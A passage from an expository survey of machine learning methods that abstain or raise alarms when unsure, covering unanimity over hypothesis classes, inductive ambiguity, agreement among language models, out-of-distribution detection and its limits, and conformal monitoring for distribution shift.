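| Ann, Cal | 1 of 4 | don't know |
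| Bob | 2 of 4 | don't know |

If Ann and Cal then come in and nothing happens, three hypotheses remain. If Bob and Cal come in next and there is a fight, the only hypothesis left is that Bob starts the fights and Dee prevents them.

If one of the twelve hypotheses is true, the owner never gives a wrong answer. The true hypothesis fits every observation, so it is never ruled out, and a unanimous answer has to match it. This holds for any sequence of groups, even one an adversary picks. The tester-learner pairs, by contrast, needed the examples to be independent draws from one distribution.

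### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Now suppose there is no peacemaker and any two regulars will fight. After the evening with Ann and Bob, the same four hypotheses remain, and all of them predict that Cal and Dee will not fight. The owner says "no fight" and is wrong. He could not have detected the error from the data, because all four hypotheses fit the data perfectly.

The mistake can also be permanent. In Li and colleagues' framework, the learner sees the outcome only after saying "don't know". If the owner says "don't know" about Ann and Cal and then sees a fight, the only hypothesis left is that Ann is the instigator and Dee the peacemaker. With one hypothesis left, there can be no disagreement, so the owner will never say "don't know" again and never see another outcome.

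Li and colleagues include a check for this failure. If no hypothesis fits the data, the truth must lie outside the class. But with yes-or-no outcomes this can never happen, because the learner sees an outcome only when its hypotheses disagree, and then at least one of them has predicted it correctly. An owner who also recorded what happened on the evenings he felt sure about would soon find that no hypothesis fit.

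A wider hypothesis class gives some protection. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a learner has been shown that an input of 2 gives an output of 2 and an input of 8 gives 4. If it considers only straight lines, the two points determine the line, and it answers 5/3 for an input of 1. If it considers only functions that measure the distance to an unknown point, that point must be 4, and it answers 3. A learner that considers both classes returns "don't know" and then receives the correct output, 3.

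### How often the learner says "don't know"

A learner that always answered "don't know" would never be wrong, so Li and colleagues also limit how often it may give that answer. In "knows what it knows" learning, an adversary picks the true function from the hypothesis class and then picks each input. The learner must either give an output within ε of the truth or answer "don't know" and observe the outcome, which may be noisy. The run fails if any output is off by more than ε, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The number of "don't know" answers must stay below a limit fixed in advance, ideally one that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

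If the class H is finite and there is no noise, the learner says "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, because each "don't know" leads to an observation that rules out at least one hypothesis. With 100 regulars, the bar owner says it at most 9,899 times, although there are about 10³⁰ possible groups. Noise raises this limit. To estimate a coin's bias to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the learner has to say "don't know" on about 185 tosses.

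The limit on "don't know" answers must hold even if the truth is outside the hypothesis class, but the accuracy guarantee need not. A learner with the wrong class therefore stops saying "don't know" within the same limit as one with the right class.

For some hypothesis classes, the number of "don't know" answers can be very large. Suppose an alarm sounds only when certain sensors are all on, and the learner doesn't know which of n sensors matter. A learner that guesses "no alarm" whenever it is in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but Li and colleagues point out that a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers.

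To see why, suppose there are three sensors and all of them matter. The learner first sees no sensors on, then each sensor alone, then each pair. The alarm never sounds, but at every step the data so far still fit the hypothesis that the sensors now on are exactly the ones that matter, which predicts an alarm. The learner therefore has to say "don't know" seven times. With twenty sensors, the same kind of sequence can force more than a million "don't know" answers.

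*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may make a few mistakes in exchange for saying "don't know" less often. A simple strategy shows how much allowing one mistake can reduce the number of "don't know" answers. With 20 sensors there are about a million hypotheses. The learner says "don't know" only if at least 1,000 hypotheses support each answer, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each "don't know" then rules out at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be only about 1,000 of them. If the majority is wrong and the learner finds out, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and from then on it can answer only when they all agree. The total is at most about 2,000 "don't know" answers and one mistake.

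### Two mappings that stand for all of them

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, found a way to check unanimity without going through the hypotheses one by one. (The Future of Life Institute's grant programme helped fund the work.) Their task was to turn questions about US geography into database queries. In the simplest version, a question is a collection of words and a query is a collection of symbols. A hypothesis, or mapping, specifies which symbols each word contributes. Suppose the training data are:

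| Question | Symbols in the query |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

The learner has to infer which word produces which symbol. The data imply that "Iowa" produces IA and "Ohio" produces OH. But the symbol for area could come from "area" or "of", and the symbol for city could come from "cities" or "in", so four mappings fit the data. All four turn "area of Ohio" into area and OH, so the learner gives that answer. For "Ohio area", two of the four leave out the symbol for area, so the learner outputs "don't know".

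To do this on a larger scale, write the word counts of the training questions as the rows of a matrix S and the symbol counts of their queries as the rows of a matrix T. A mapping is a matrix M of non-negative whole numbers, and it fits the data if

SM = T.

A mapping M gives a new question with word counts x the output xM. To check whether all consistent mappings agree on the output, Khani and colleagues draw a random weight for each symbol, which turns any output into a single number. They then find the largest and smallest values of this number over all consistent mappings. If the two values are equal, then with probability 1 all the mappings agree. Each new question requires solving two integer linear programs, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

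The method becomes much faster if words may contribute fractions of a symbol. This adds mappings to the consistent set, so unanimity becomes rarer, but a unanimous answer is still right because the true mapping is still in the set. The larger set is also convex, which allows a shortcut:

1. Solve one linear program to find a consistent mapping M₁ that lies inside the set, away from its edges.
2. Draw a second mapping M₂ at random from a small ball around M₁ within the set.
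3. For each new question, compute xM₁ and xM₂. Answer if they are equal, and otherwise say "don't know".

For example, M₁ might assign 0.5 of the symbol to "area" and 0.5 to "of", while M₂ assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Both give a total of 1 for "area of Ohio". For "Ohio area", M₁ gives 0.5 and M₂ gives 0.3, so the learner abstains.

Two mappings are enough because the learner draws the second, M₂, at random from the ball. If the consistent mappings disagree about a question, those that match M₁ on it form a thin slice through the ball, and M₂ has probability zero of landing in that slice. This argument requires M₂ to vary in every direction that the data do not constrain.

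If words may also contribute negative amounts, the learner can answer exactly the questions it can build by adding and subtracting training questions. For example, "area of Ohio" is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". Li and colleagues apply the same algebra to a traveller learning the cost of each stretch of road. In their example, a learner that fits one plausible set of costs keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers one that costs 12.

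### Results on real questions

Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard dataset with 600 training questions and 280 test questions. The method's assumptions don't hold for real questions. For example, "largest" refers to length in "largest river" and to size in "largest city", so they used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. No mapping fitted all the training data either, so they found the mapping with the smallest total error and removed every example it didn't fit exactly. They also merged two of the symbols and allowed negative contributions, which suited the data better.

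The learner's precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 100 percent with every amount of training data tested. With the full training set, it found the right symbols for 70 percent of the test questions. For 84 percent of those, the symbols could be assembled into a query in only one way, so it produced a complete query for 59 percent of all test questions. Because none of its answers was wrong, 70 and 59 percent are also the shares of questions it answered. The best system at the time had precision and recall of 91.1 percent, though the comparison is inexact because such systems used more hand-designed features.

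The theorem can't explain this perfect record, since its assumptions didn't hold. The record also covers only about 165 complete queries, and a system with a 1 percent error rate would produce that many without an error about one time in five.

### Data that fit more than one concept

GeoQuery's learner could be unsure only about a fixed list of words. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, posed a more open-ended problem. The problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification, is to build a system that notices when its training data leave the classification of a new case highly uncertain, and consults a person only then.

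They illustrate it with a story in which the US army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it had learned to recognise brightness.

The story is probably a fable, and its details vary. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) cites the same 1992 source, but in his version the network looks for tanks hidden in woods, and the pictures with tanks are the cloudy ones. In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, they are the sunny ones. The 1992 text, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern, concludes that it probably never happened. A summary of that investigation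 quoted by Mateos (2017) suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

Taylor and colleagues also report a better-sourced case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides varied from day to day. A classifier learned to use bubble size to tell the bugs apart with high accuracy.

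A unanimity rule would handle the tank problem if its hypothesis class contained both "tank type" and "brightness". The two hypotheses disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would output "don't know". But a typical learner settles on the simplest boundary that works and doesn't search for others. Arbital points out that asking the user about borderline cases doesn't fix this. A learner that has settled on brightness might show the user random patterns of medium brightness. The user would label them "not a tank", and the learner would infer that tanks must be brighter. The learner needs to detect that a different concept also fits the data. One of Arbital's suggestions is to block the concept the learner has found and see whether it can learn a substantially different one.

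A commenter on the Arbital entry argued that a fairly capable reasoner could already predict how a person would classify the odd picture, so the hard part is getting it to care about the answer. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what the user wants, can't assume it has already solved that problem.

A system that noticed every ambiguity would be almost as bad as one that noticed none. Soares imagines a system that learns what people value from labelled examples and spends a week asking about wind patterns, then another asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking human shapes need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. The unanimity rule has the same weakness, because a single surviving hypothesis that disagrees with the rest can block an answer, however silly it is. If the class contains every possible function, the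 learner will answer "don't know" for every case it hasn't already seen.

Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. A child who has seen three different horses called "horse" does not seriously consider that the word might mean "any horse except a Clydesdale". Bayesian models of concept learning reproduce this by giving contrived categories a low prior. An ambiguity is then important when the competing hypotheses are all reasonably probable and lead to very different outcomes. This only moves the problem into the prior, which has to favor hypotheses about brains over hypotheses about wind.

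The prior also matters for the assumption that the truth is in the class. Taylor and colleagues doubt that any practical class will contain it. They note that an existing version of "knows what it knows" learning tolerates some such failures, but that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for linear functions. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by Jessica Taylor, proposes a weaker assumption. Let P be the unknown prior that a perfectly informed designer would use. The learner's own prior Q must satisfy

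Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every labelling function f.

Q may then contain nonsense, as long as at least a 1/k share of it is sound. With k = 1,000, the learner's total log-loss exceeds that of P by at most about 10 bits. But this bound limits only average performance, and 10 extra bits still allow several confident mistakes.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large training set, but it is easy to train several and compare them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studied underspecified training procedures, meaning those that can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

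D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe fifty image classifiers with the same design and training data. They differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. Their scores on the standard test were practically identical, but some scores varied by orders of magnitude more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions of the test images.

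The same thing happened in medical applications. Models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more than the standard test would suggest when the photographs came from a new type of camera. Models that recognise skin conditions were stable overall but varied on patients with particular skin types. In models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much a model relied on the patient's physiology and how much on traces of the hospital's routines.

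Someone who trains a single model gets one of these solutions by accident and can't see the others, so it is useful to train several and check for disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence, because fifty networks trained by one procedure don't vary in every direction the data leave open, as Khani and colleagues' random second mapping does. If the procedure favours simple features, all fifty may learn brightness and agree about every tank. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deals with this by training models under constraints that make them differ. The number of such models that still fit the data measures how far the problem is from having a unique solution. The method also finds features that ordinary training misses.

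### Agreement among language models

An easy version of this test for language models is to ask one model the same question several times. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (October 2026), Song, Zheng and colleagues asked each of their models 1,700 multiple-choice questions eight times, with the options once in the original order, once in reverse and six times in random orders. They counted an answer as unanimous if the model chose the same option all eight times, wherever it appeared in the list.

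The main model they tested was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it is given. One version was unanimous on 57.7 percent of the questions and the other on 59.1 percent, and between 36.7 and 37.9 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Six general language models were unanimous on 35 to 81 percent of the questions, and between 17.8 and 21.5 percent of their unanimous answers were wrong. Jev's unanimous answers were still more accurate than its answers overall, only about half of which were right. On an easier set of 300 questions, 8 to 9 percent of its unanimous answers were wrong.

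Agreement can be even weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the options stay in the same order. One open imitation of Jev chose the same option on all eight tries for each of the 1,700 questions, and 887 of those answers were wrong.

Agreement between different models is a better test. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) used four models from different developers. Each answered every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the panel was unanimous if all four final answers matched.

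| Questions | Accuracy of the panel's most common answer | Coverage when unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

When the models disagree, the fallback can be to query more models. Liu ran two models first and used the full panel of four only if those two gave different answers. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always using all four and took an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

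The GPQA figure comes from only 26 unanimous answers, of which six were wrong. Liu examined the six and found that two were correct but in a form the marking program didn't recognise. In one of the other four, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. In another, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA is also oddly low. Song and colleagues report averages of 73 and 77 percent for the two versions of Jev on the benchmark's 198 questions, so the way Liu posed or marked the questions may explain some of the unanimous errors.

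Chance can't account for how often the models agreed on a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, the panel of four did so on 14.3 percent of all questions. If each model erred independently on 55 percent of the questions and chose evenly among nine wrong options, all four would pick the same wrong option on about 0.013 percent of questions, roughly a thousandth of the measured rate.

Liu models the rate of unanimous errors as

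(chance that all M models are wrong) × s^M,

where s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. On GPQA, s is about 0.49. If all four models are wrong on 40 percent of the questions, the formula gives 2.3 percent, compared with a measured 3.0 percent.

Choosing more varied models lowers the first factor. Liu measured how strongly errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the models always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the benefit came from using different models instead of sampling one repeatedly, and errors were still substantially correlated even between models from different developers.

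A larger panel would not make unanimous errors as rare as the formula implies. The term s^M shrinks quickly as M grows, but s is an average over questions. On questions where every model has learned the same convention, s is close to 1, so forty models would agree on the wrong answer almost as often as four. No model on the panel then gives the correct answer, just as the bar owner's twelve hypotheses did not include a brawl without a peacemaker.

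## Neural networks that try to recognise unfamiliar data

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs must answer "cat" or "dog" even when shown a photograph of an aeroplane, and several such classifiers may agree on the answer. Out-of-distribution detectors instead score each input by how much it differs from the training data and reject those that score above a threshold, usually by abstaining. Most detectors lack the guarantees that tester-learner pairs give for simple classifiers, but they work with neural networks of any size.

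Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. The other 5 percent are false alarms, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass is the rate of missed failures. Another measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Three kinds of score

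The simplest score uses the classifier's own uncertainty. A network computes one number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes).

The detector rejects inputs whose top probability is low, on the theory that a classifier should assign lower top probabilities to inputs unlike its training data. For example, softmax gives the top class a probability of 98 percent when the logits are 5, 1 and 0, but only 49 percent when they are 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

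Other detectors measure distance in the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Images of one class tend to form a cluster there, so an image far from every cluster may be unfamiliar. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary. For example, a difference of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3.

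A third score is the likelihood that a generative model assigns to an input. The model learns the distribution of the training inputs without using their labels. If the likelihood is low, the classifier probably had few similar examples to learn from. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check in 1994, and many researchers considered it the most principled of the three.

### House numbers that looked more likely than the training data

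Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the likelihood score can fail completely. They trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

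| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| A single uniform colour | 0.59 |

Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the gap between new CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejects unlikely images would accept the house numbers and reject some of the animals. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

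Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. Similarly, suppose a model is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values drawn from a narrower curve, with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5, lie closer to the model's peak, so on average the model gives them a higher likelihood than values drawn from its own curve. These small differences add up over thousands of dimensions. As this explanation predicts, reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood. But the mathematical argument is a local approximation for a restricted version of Glow, so it doesn't fully explain the other models.

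The model assigns house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them, because likelihood here is a density, and the probability of a region also depends on its volume. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) applies this idea to images. Simple images can vary in only a few independent ways (a uniformly coloured one is determined by three numbers), so the region around them can have a high density and still contain very little probability. Combining the likelihood score with an estimate of how many independent ways an image can vary produced a much better detector.

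One could instead reject any input that is not typical, such as a point at the origin of the Gaussian. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that whether an input is typical depends on which property one checks. The origin is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates. An analyst choosing what to compare in a posterior predictive check has the same difficulty.

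They also argue that a perfect generative model would not solve the problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Likelihood under the exact model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred very far to the left fits that data terribly, but it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. Good detection depends on how likely an input is under the unfamiliar distribution relative to the familiar one, and a model of the familiar data provides only the second of these likelihoods.

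The level of detail a model learns also affects which inputs it treats as unlikely. Suppose half the training data are dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, spread evenly over 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any one dog breed a probability 100 times lower than any one cat breed, although both appear in the training data.

### Ambiguous inputs and new ones

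Li and colleagues make a similar case against scores based on classifiers. An uncertainty score measures how uncertain the classification is, and a distance score measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Training does not reward a classifier for learning features that don't help separate its own classes. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, so using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

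Uncertainty scores can also make the opposite error and flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar because they are ambiguous. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of them show several objects but have only one official label. A good classifier should be unsure about these photographs, even though they come from the same source as its training data. Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, and found that uncertainty scores distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

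They then tested 14 networks trained for ImageNet on three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures, and photographs of plants and animals. When the score was the network's top probability and the threshold was set to pass 95 percent of familiar images, an average of 66.5 percent of unfamiliar images also passed. If 100 of 1,000 incoming images are unfamiliar, such a detector will reject about 34 of them along with 45 familiar ones, so more than half of its rejections will be wrong.

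Results for language were even worse. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96 percent accurate on its own kind of data, but at least 95 percent of examples from a second collection, based on image captions, passed as familiar. These were less clearly failures, because the second collection poses the same task and the model may well have answered correctly. Li and colleagues say that many users would rather have a model cope with a mild change than flag it.

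### Larger models, more data and practice outliers

Larger models trained on more data recognise unfamiliar images better, but performance improves slowly with scale. With ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, 77 percent of the ImageNet-OOD images and 66 percent of the textures passed as familiar. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest model in the comparison, trained on internet-scale data, 56 percent of the ImageNet-OOD images and 48 percent of the textures still did.

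To find out how well any distance score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest model's features, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might separate some of the images that the linear one could not.

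Existing scores fell well short of that limit, mostly because they include irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of the other two sets, so choosing the right directions would require knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive.

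Part of the apparent gain from more data arises because some models had already seen the "unfamiliar" images in training. Among 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

Designers can also show a network examples of unfamiliar data during training. In a method called outlier exposure, the network learns to assign equal probability to every class when given an outlier. This improved detection on most of the tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects photographed or processed differently. Adding an "other" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar data the network later receives. One network learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in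 "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much plausible networks disagree, but this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate. In Li and colleagues' test with three classes (planes, dogs and trucks), adding training examples from those classes made detection worse. With enough examples, the plausible networks agree closely about where the boundaries between classes lie, even in regions where no plane, dog or truck has appeared.

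### When detection is impossible to learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can succeed at detecting unfamiliar data in general. In their setting, the learner trains only on examples from a familiar distribution. It is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions, and must classify the familiar ones and flag the rest. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best possible in its hypothesis class, at a guaranteed rate, for every allowed pair of distributions.

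This is impossible if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap. In the extreme case, the two are identical. If 10 percent of the inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything and has an error rate of 10 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything and has the same error rate. The training data look the same in both cases, so a method can't use them to choose between the two rules. Any rule's error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so its error rate must be at least 50 percent in one of them.

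In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for detectors judged only by how they rank inputs. These results hold even though the AUROC, which measures ranking, doesn't depend on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Fang and colleagues showed that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for any hypothesis class that has finite VC dimension and includes both a rule that flags every input and rules that accept arbitrarily many. Ordinary networks of a fixed size have finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make classification learnable. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it is little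 help in practice.

Fang and colleagues also found a necessary and sufficient condition for detection to be learnable when there are only finitely many familiar distributions. For each of them, one hypothesis must be close to the best both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Whether this holds depends on what kinds of unfamiliar data the designer expects, so they advise against looking for a universal detector.

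### Assumptions that make it possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish uniform learning, where one sample size works for every allowed pair of distributions, from non-uniform learning, where the learner eventually succeeds but may need more data for some pairs than for others.

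| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a known distance apart | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
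| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | yes | no |

A learner may be unable to recognise unfamiliar inputs even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. For example, if the familiar inputs are a million numbers scattered between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar ones are another million scattered among them, a learner that has seen a thousand of the familiar numbers can't tell which list a new number belongs to. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair without overlap, which is 25 percent when the shares are equal.

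A general method is to accept an input only if no unfamiliar distribution that is still possible could have produced it. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance apart, the detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar ones less often as the training examples fill up the familiar region.

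How fast false alarms become rarer as training examples are added depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose the familiar inputs lie in a square with sides of length 1, and the known distance is 0.1. One can divide the square into 225 cells, small enough that any two points in the same cell are within 0.1 of each other. With 10,000 training examples, on average less than 1 percent of familiar inputs will land in a cell without an example, and only these can cause false alarms. A ten-dimensional cube needs about 10^15 cells for the same distance.

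Assuming that the familiar region is convex may not be enough for a learner to recognise familiar inputs. Under that assumption, the convex hull of the training examples is certain to lie inside the region, so the learner could accept everything in the hull. But if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle, the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so it excludes almost every future familiar input.

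Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. That is plausible for photographs and textures. But a network's features can close a gap that exists in the images, as they did for cats and dogs, and the learner has no unfamiliar examples to check whether this has happened.

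### Betting on the order of the data

A system in use receives a stream of inputs, and many slightly odd inputs together can provide evidence of a change even when no single one does. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that classical methods for detecting such a change need strong assumptions about the distributions before and after it. Conformal test martingales assume much less. They test only whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

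Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe how the test works:

1. Give each example a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the true outcome.
2. When a new example arrives, compute its p-value, the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
3. Before seeing each p-value, choose a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1, and then multiply the capital by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
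4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches, say, 100 times its starting value.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so each bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. If the model starts making larger errors, small p-values become common and bets with ε = −1 make money. A run of p-values of 0.1 would multiply the capital by 1.4 each time and trigger the alarm after 14 examples, while a run of p-values of 0.4 would take 49 examples.

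The test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict, the data are no longer exchangeable but the model still works. WATCH deals with this by reweighting the earlier examples. If half of the earlier patients were young and 80 percent of the new ones are, each young patient in the record counts 1.6 times and each older one 0.4 times. WATCH then computes its p-values by comparing each new patient with a record that has the new mix of ages.

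WATCH runs this weighted test alongside an ordinary one that uses only the inputs. The two together suggest a cause:

| Test on inputs | Weighted test | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild change, handled by reweighting | More young adults |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different to handle by reweighting | Much older patients than in training |
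| Detects nothing | Alarm | Inputs now lead to different outcomes | A new microbe that is severe in children |

This fallback is more useful than an alarm alone because the three cases call for different responses. However, the weighted test's false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights, and the system has to estimate them. The test also needs the true outcomes, which often arrive late or never.

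### Detecting a late change without labels

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only a score for each input, such as the classifier's uncertainty. It also addresses two weaknesses of the usual conformal test. One is contamination, in which scores from after a change join the pool that later scores are compared with, so the changed data gradually begin to look normal.

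Their monitor, like an earlier one by Shaer and colleagues, compares new scores with a fixed reference set from before deployment. A finite reference set doesn't give exact ranks, so the monitor deducts a small amount from every bet to allow for the possible error. With 1,000 reference examples and 95 percent confidence in the set, this deduction cancels the gain from any change that moves the average rank by less than about 0.043. If the alarm level is 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most about 6 percent, including 5 percentage points for the chance that the reference set is unrepresentative.

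A monitor of this kind can work even with a poor score. A score with an AUROC of 0.6 is nearly useless on single inputs, but if all inputs become unfamiliar, their average rank rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With 1,000 reference examples, the best fixed bet would then multiply the capital by 100 after roughly 250 inputs. If the score doesn't change, as with the dogs that looked like trucks, more data won't help.

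The other weakness is that detection is slow when the change comes late. A bettor who keeps betting while nothing is wrong loses capital to the tax and has to win it back afterwards. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the earlier monitor's median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. Their own monitor divides its starting capital among many bettors who each hold cash until a different starting time, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing.

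That bettor holds only a small part of the capital, so the alarm still comes later than it would if the time of the change were known. For a change after t observations, the capital must grow by an extra factor of roughly t. In the example with an AUROC of 0.6, this adds about 440 inputs to the delay for a change after 4,000 observations and 480 for one after 8,000, ignoring smaller terms. Liu and colleagues proved that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of t for any method with this kind of false-alarm guarantee. In tests on simulated data and corrupted ImageNet photographs, their monitor detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier monitors did.

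### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm about the inputs doesn't measure how often the model is now wrong. Without further assumptions, this can't be estimated from unlabelled data either, because the labels may change while the inputs stay the same, as in the flipped-label case that limits the tests for distribution shift. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives the example of a model that correctly labels the digits 0 and 1 until people swap the meanings of the two symbols.

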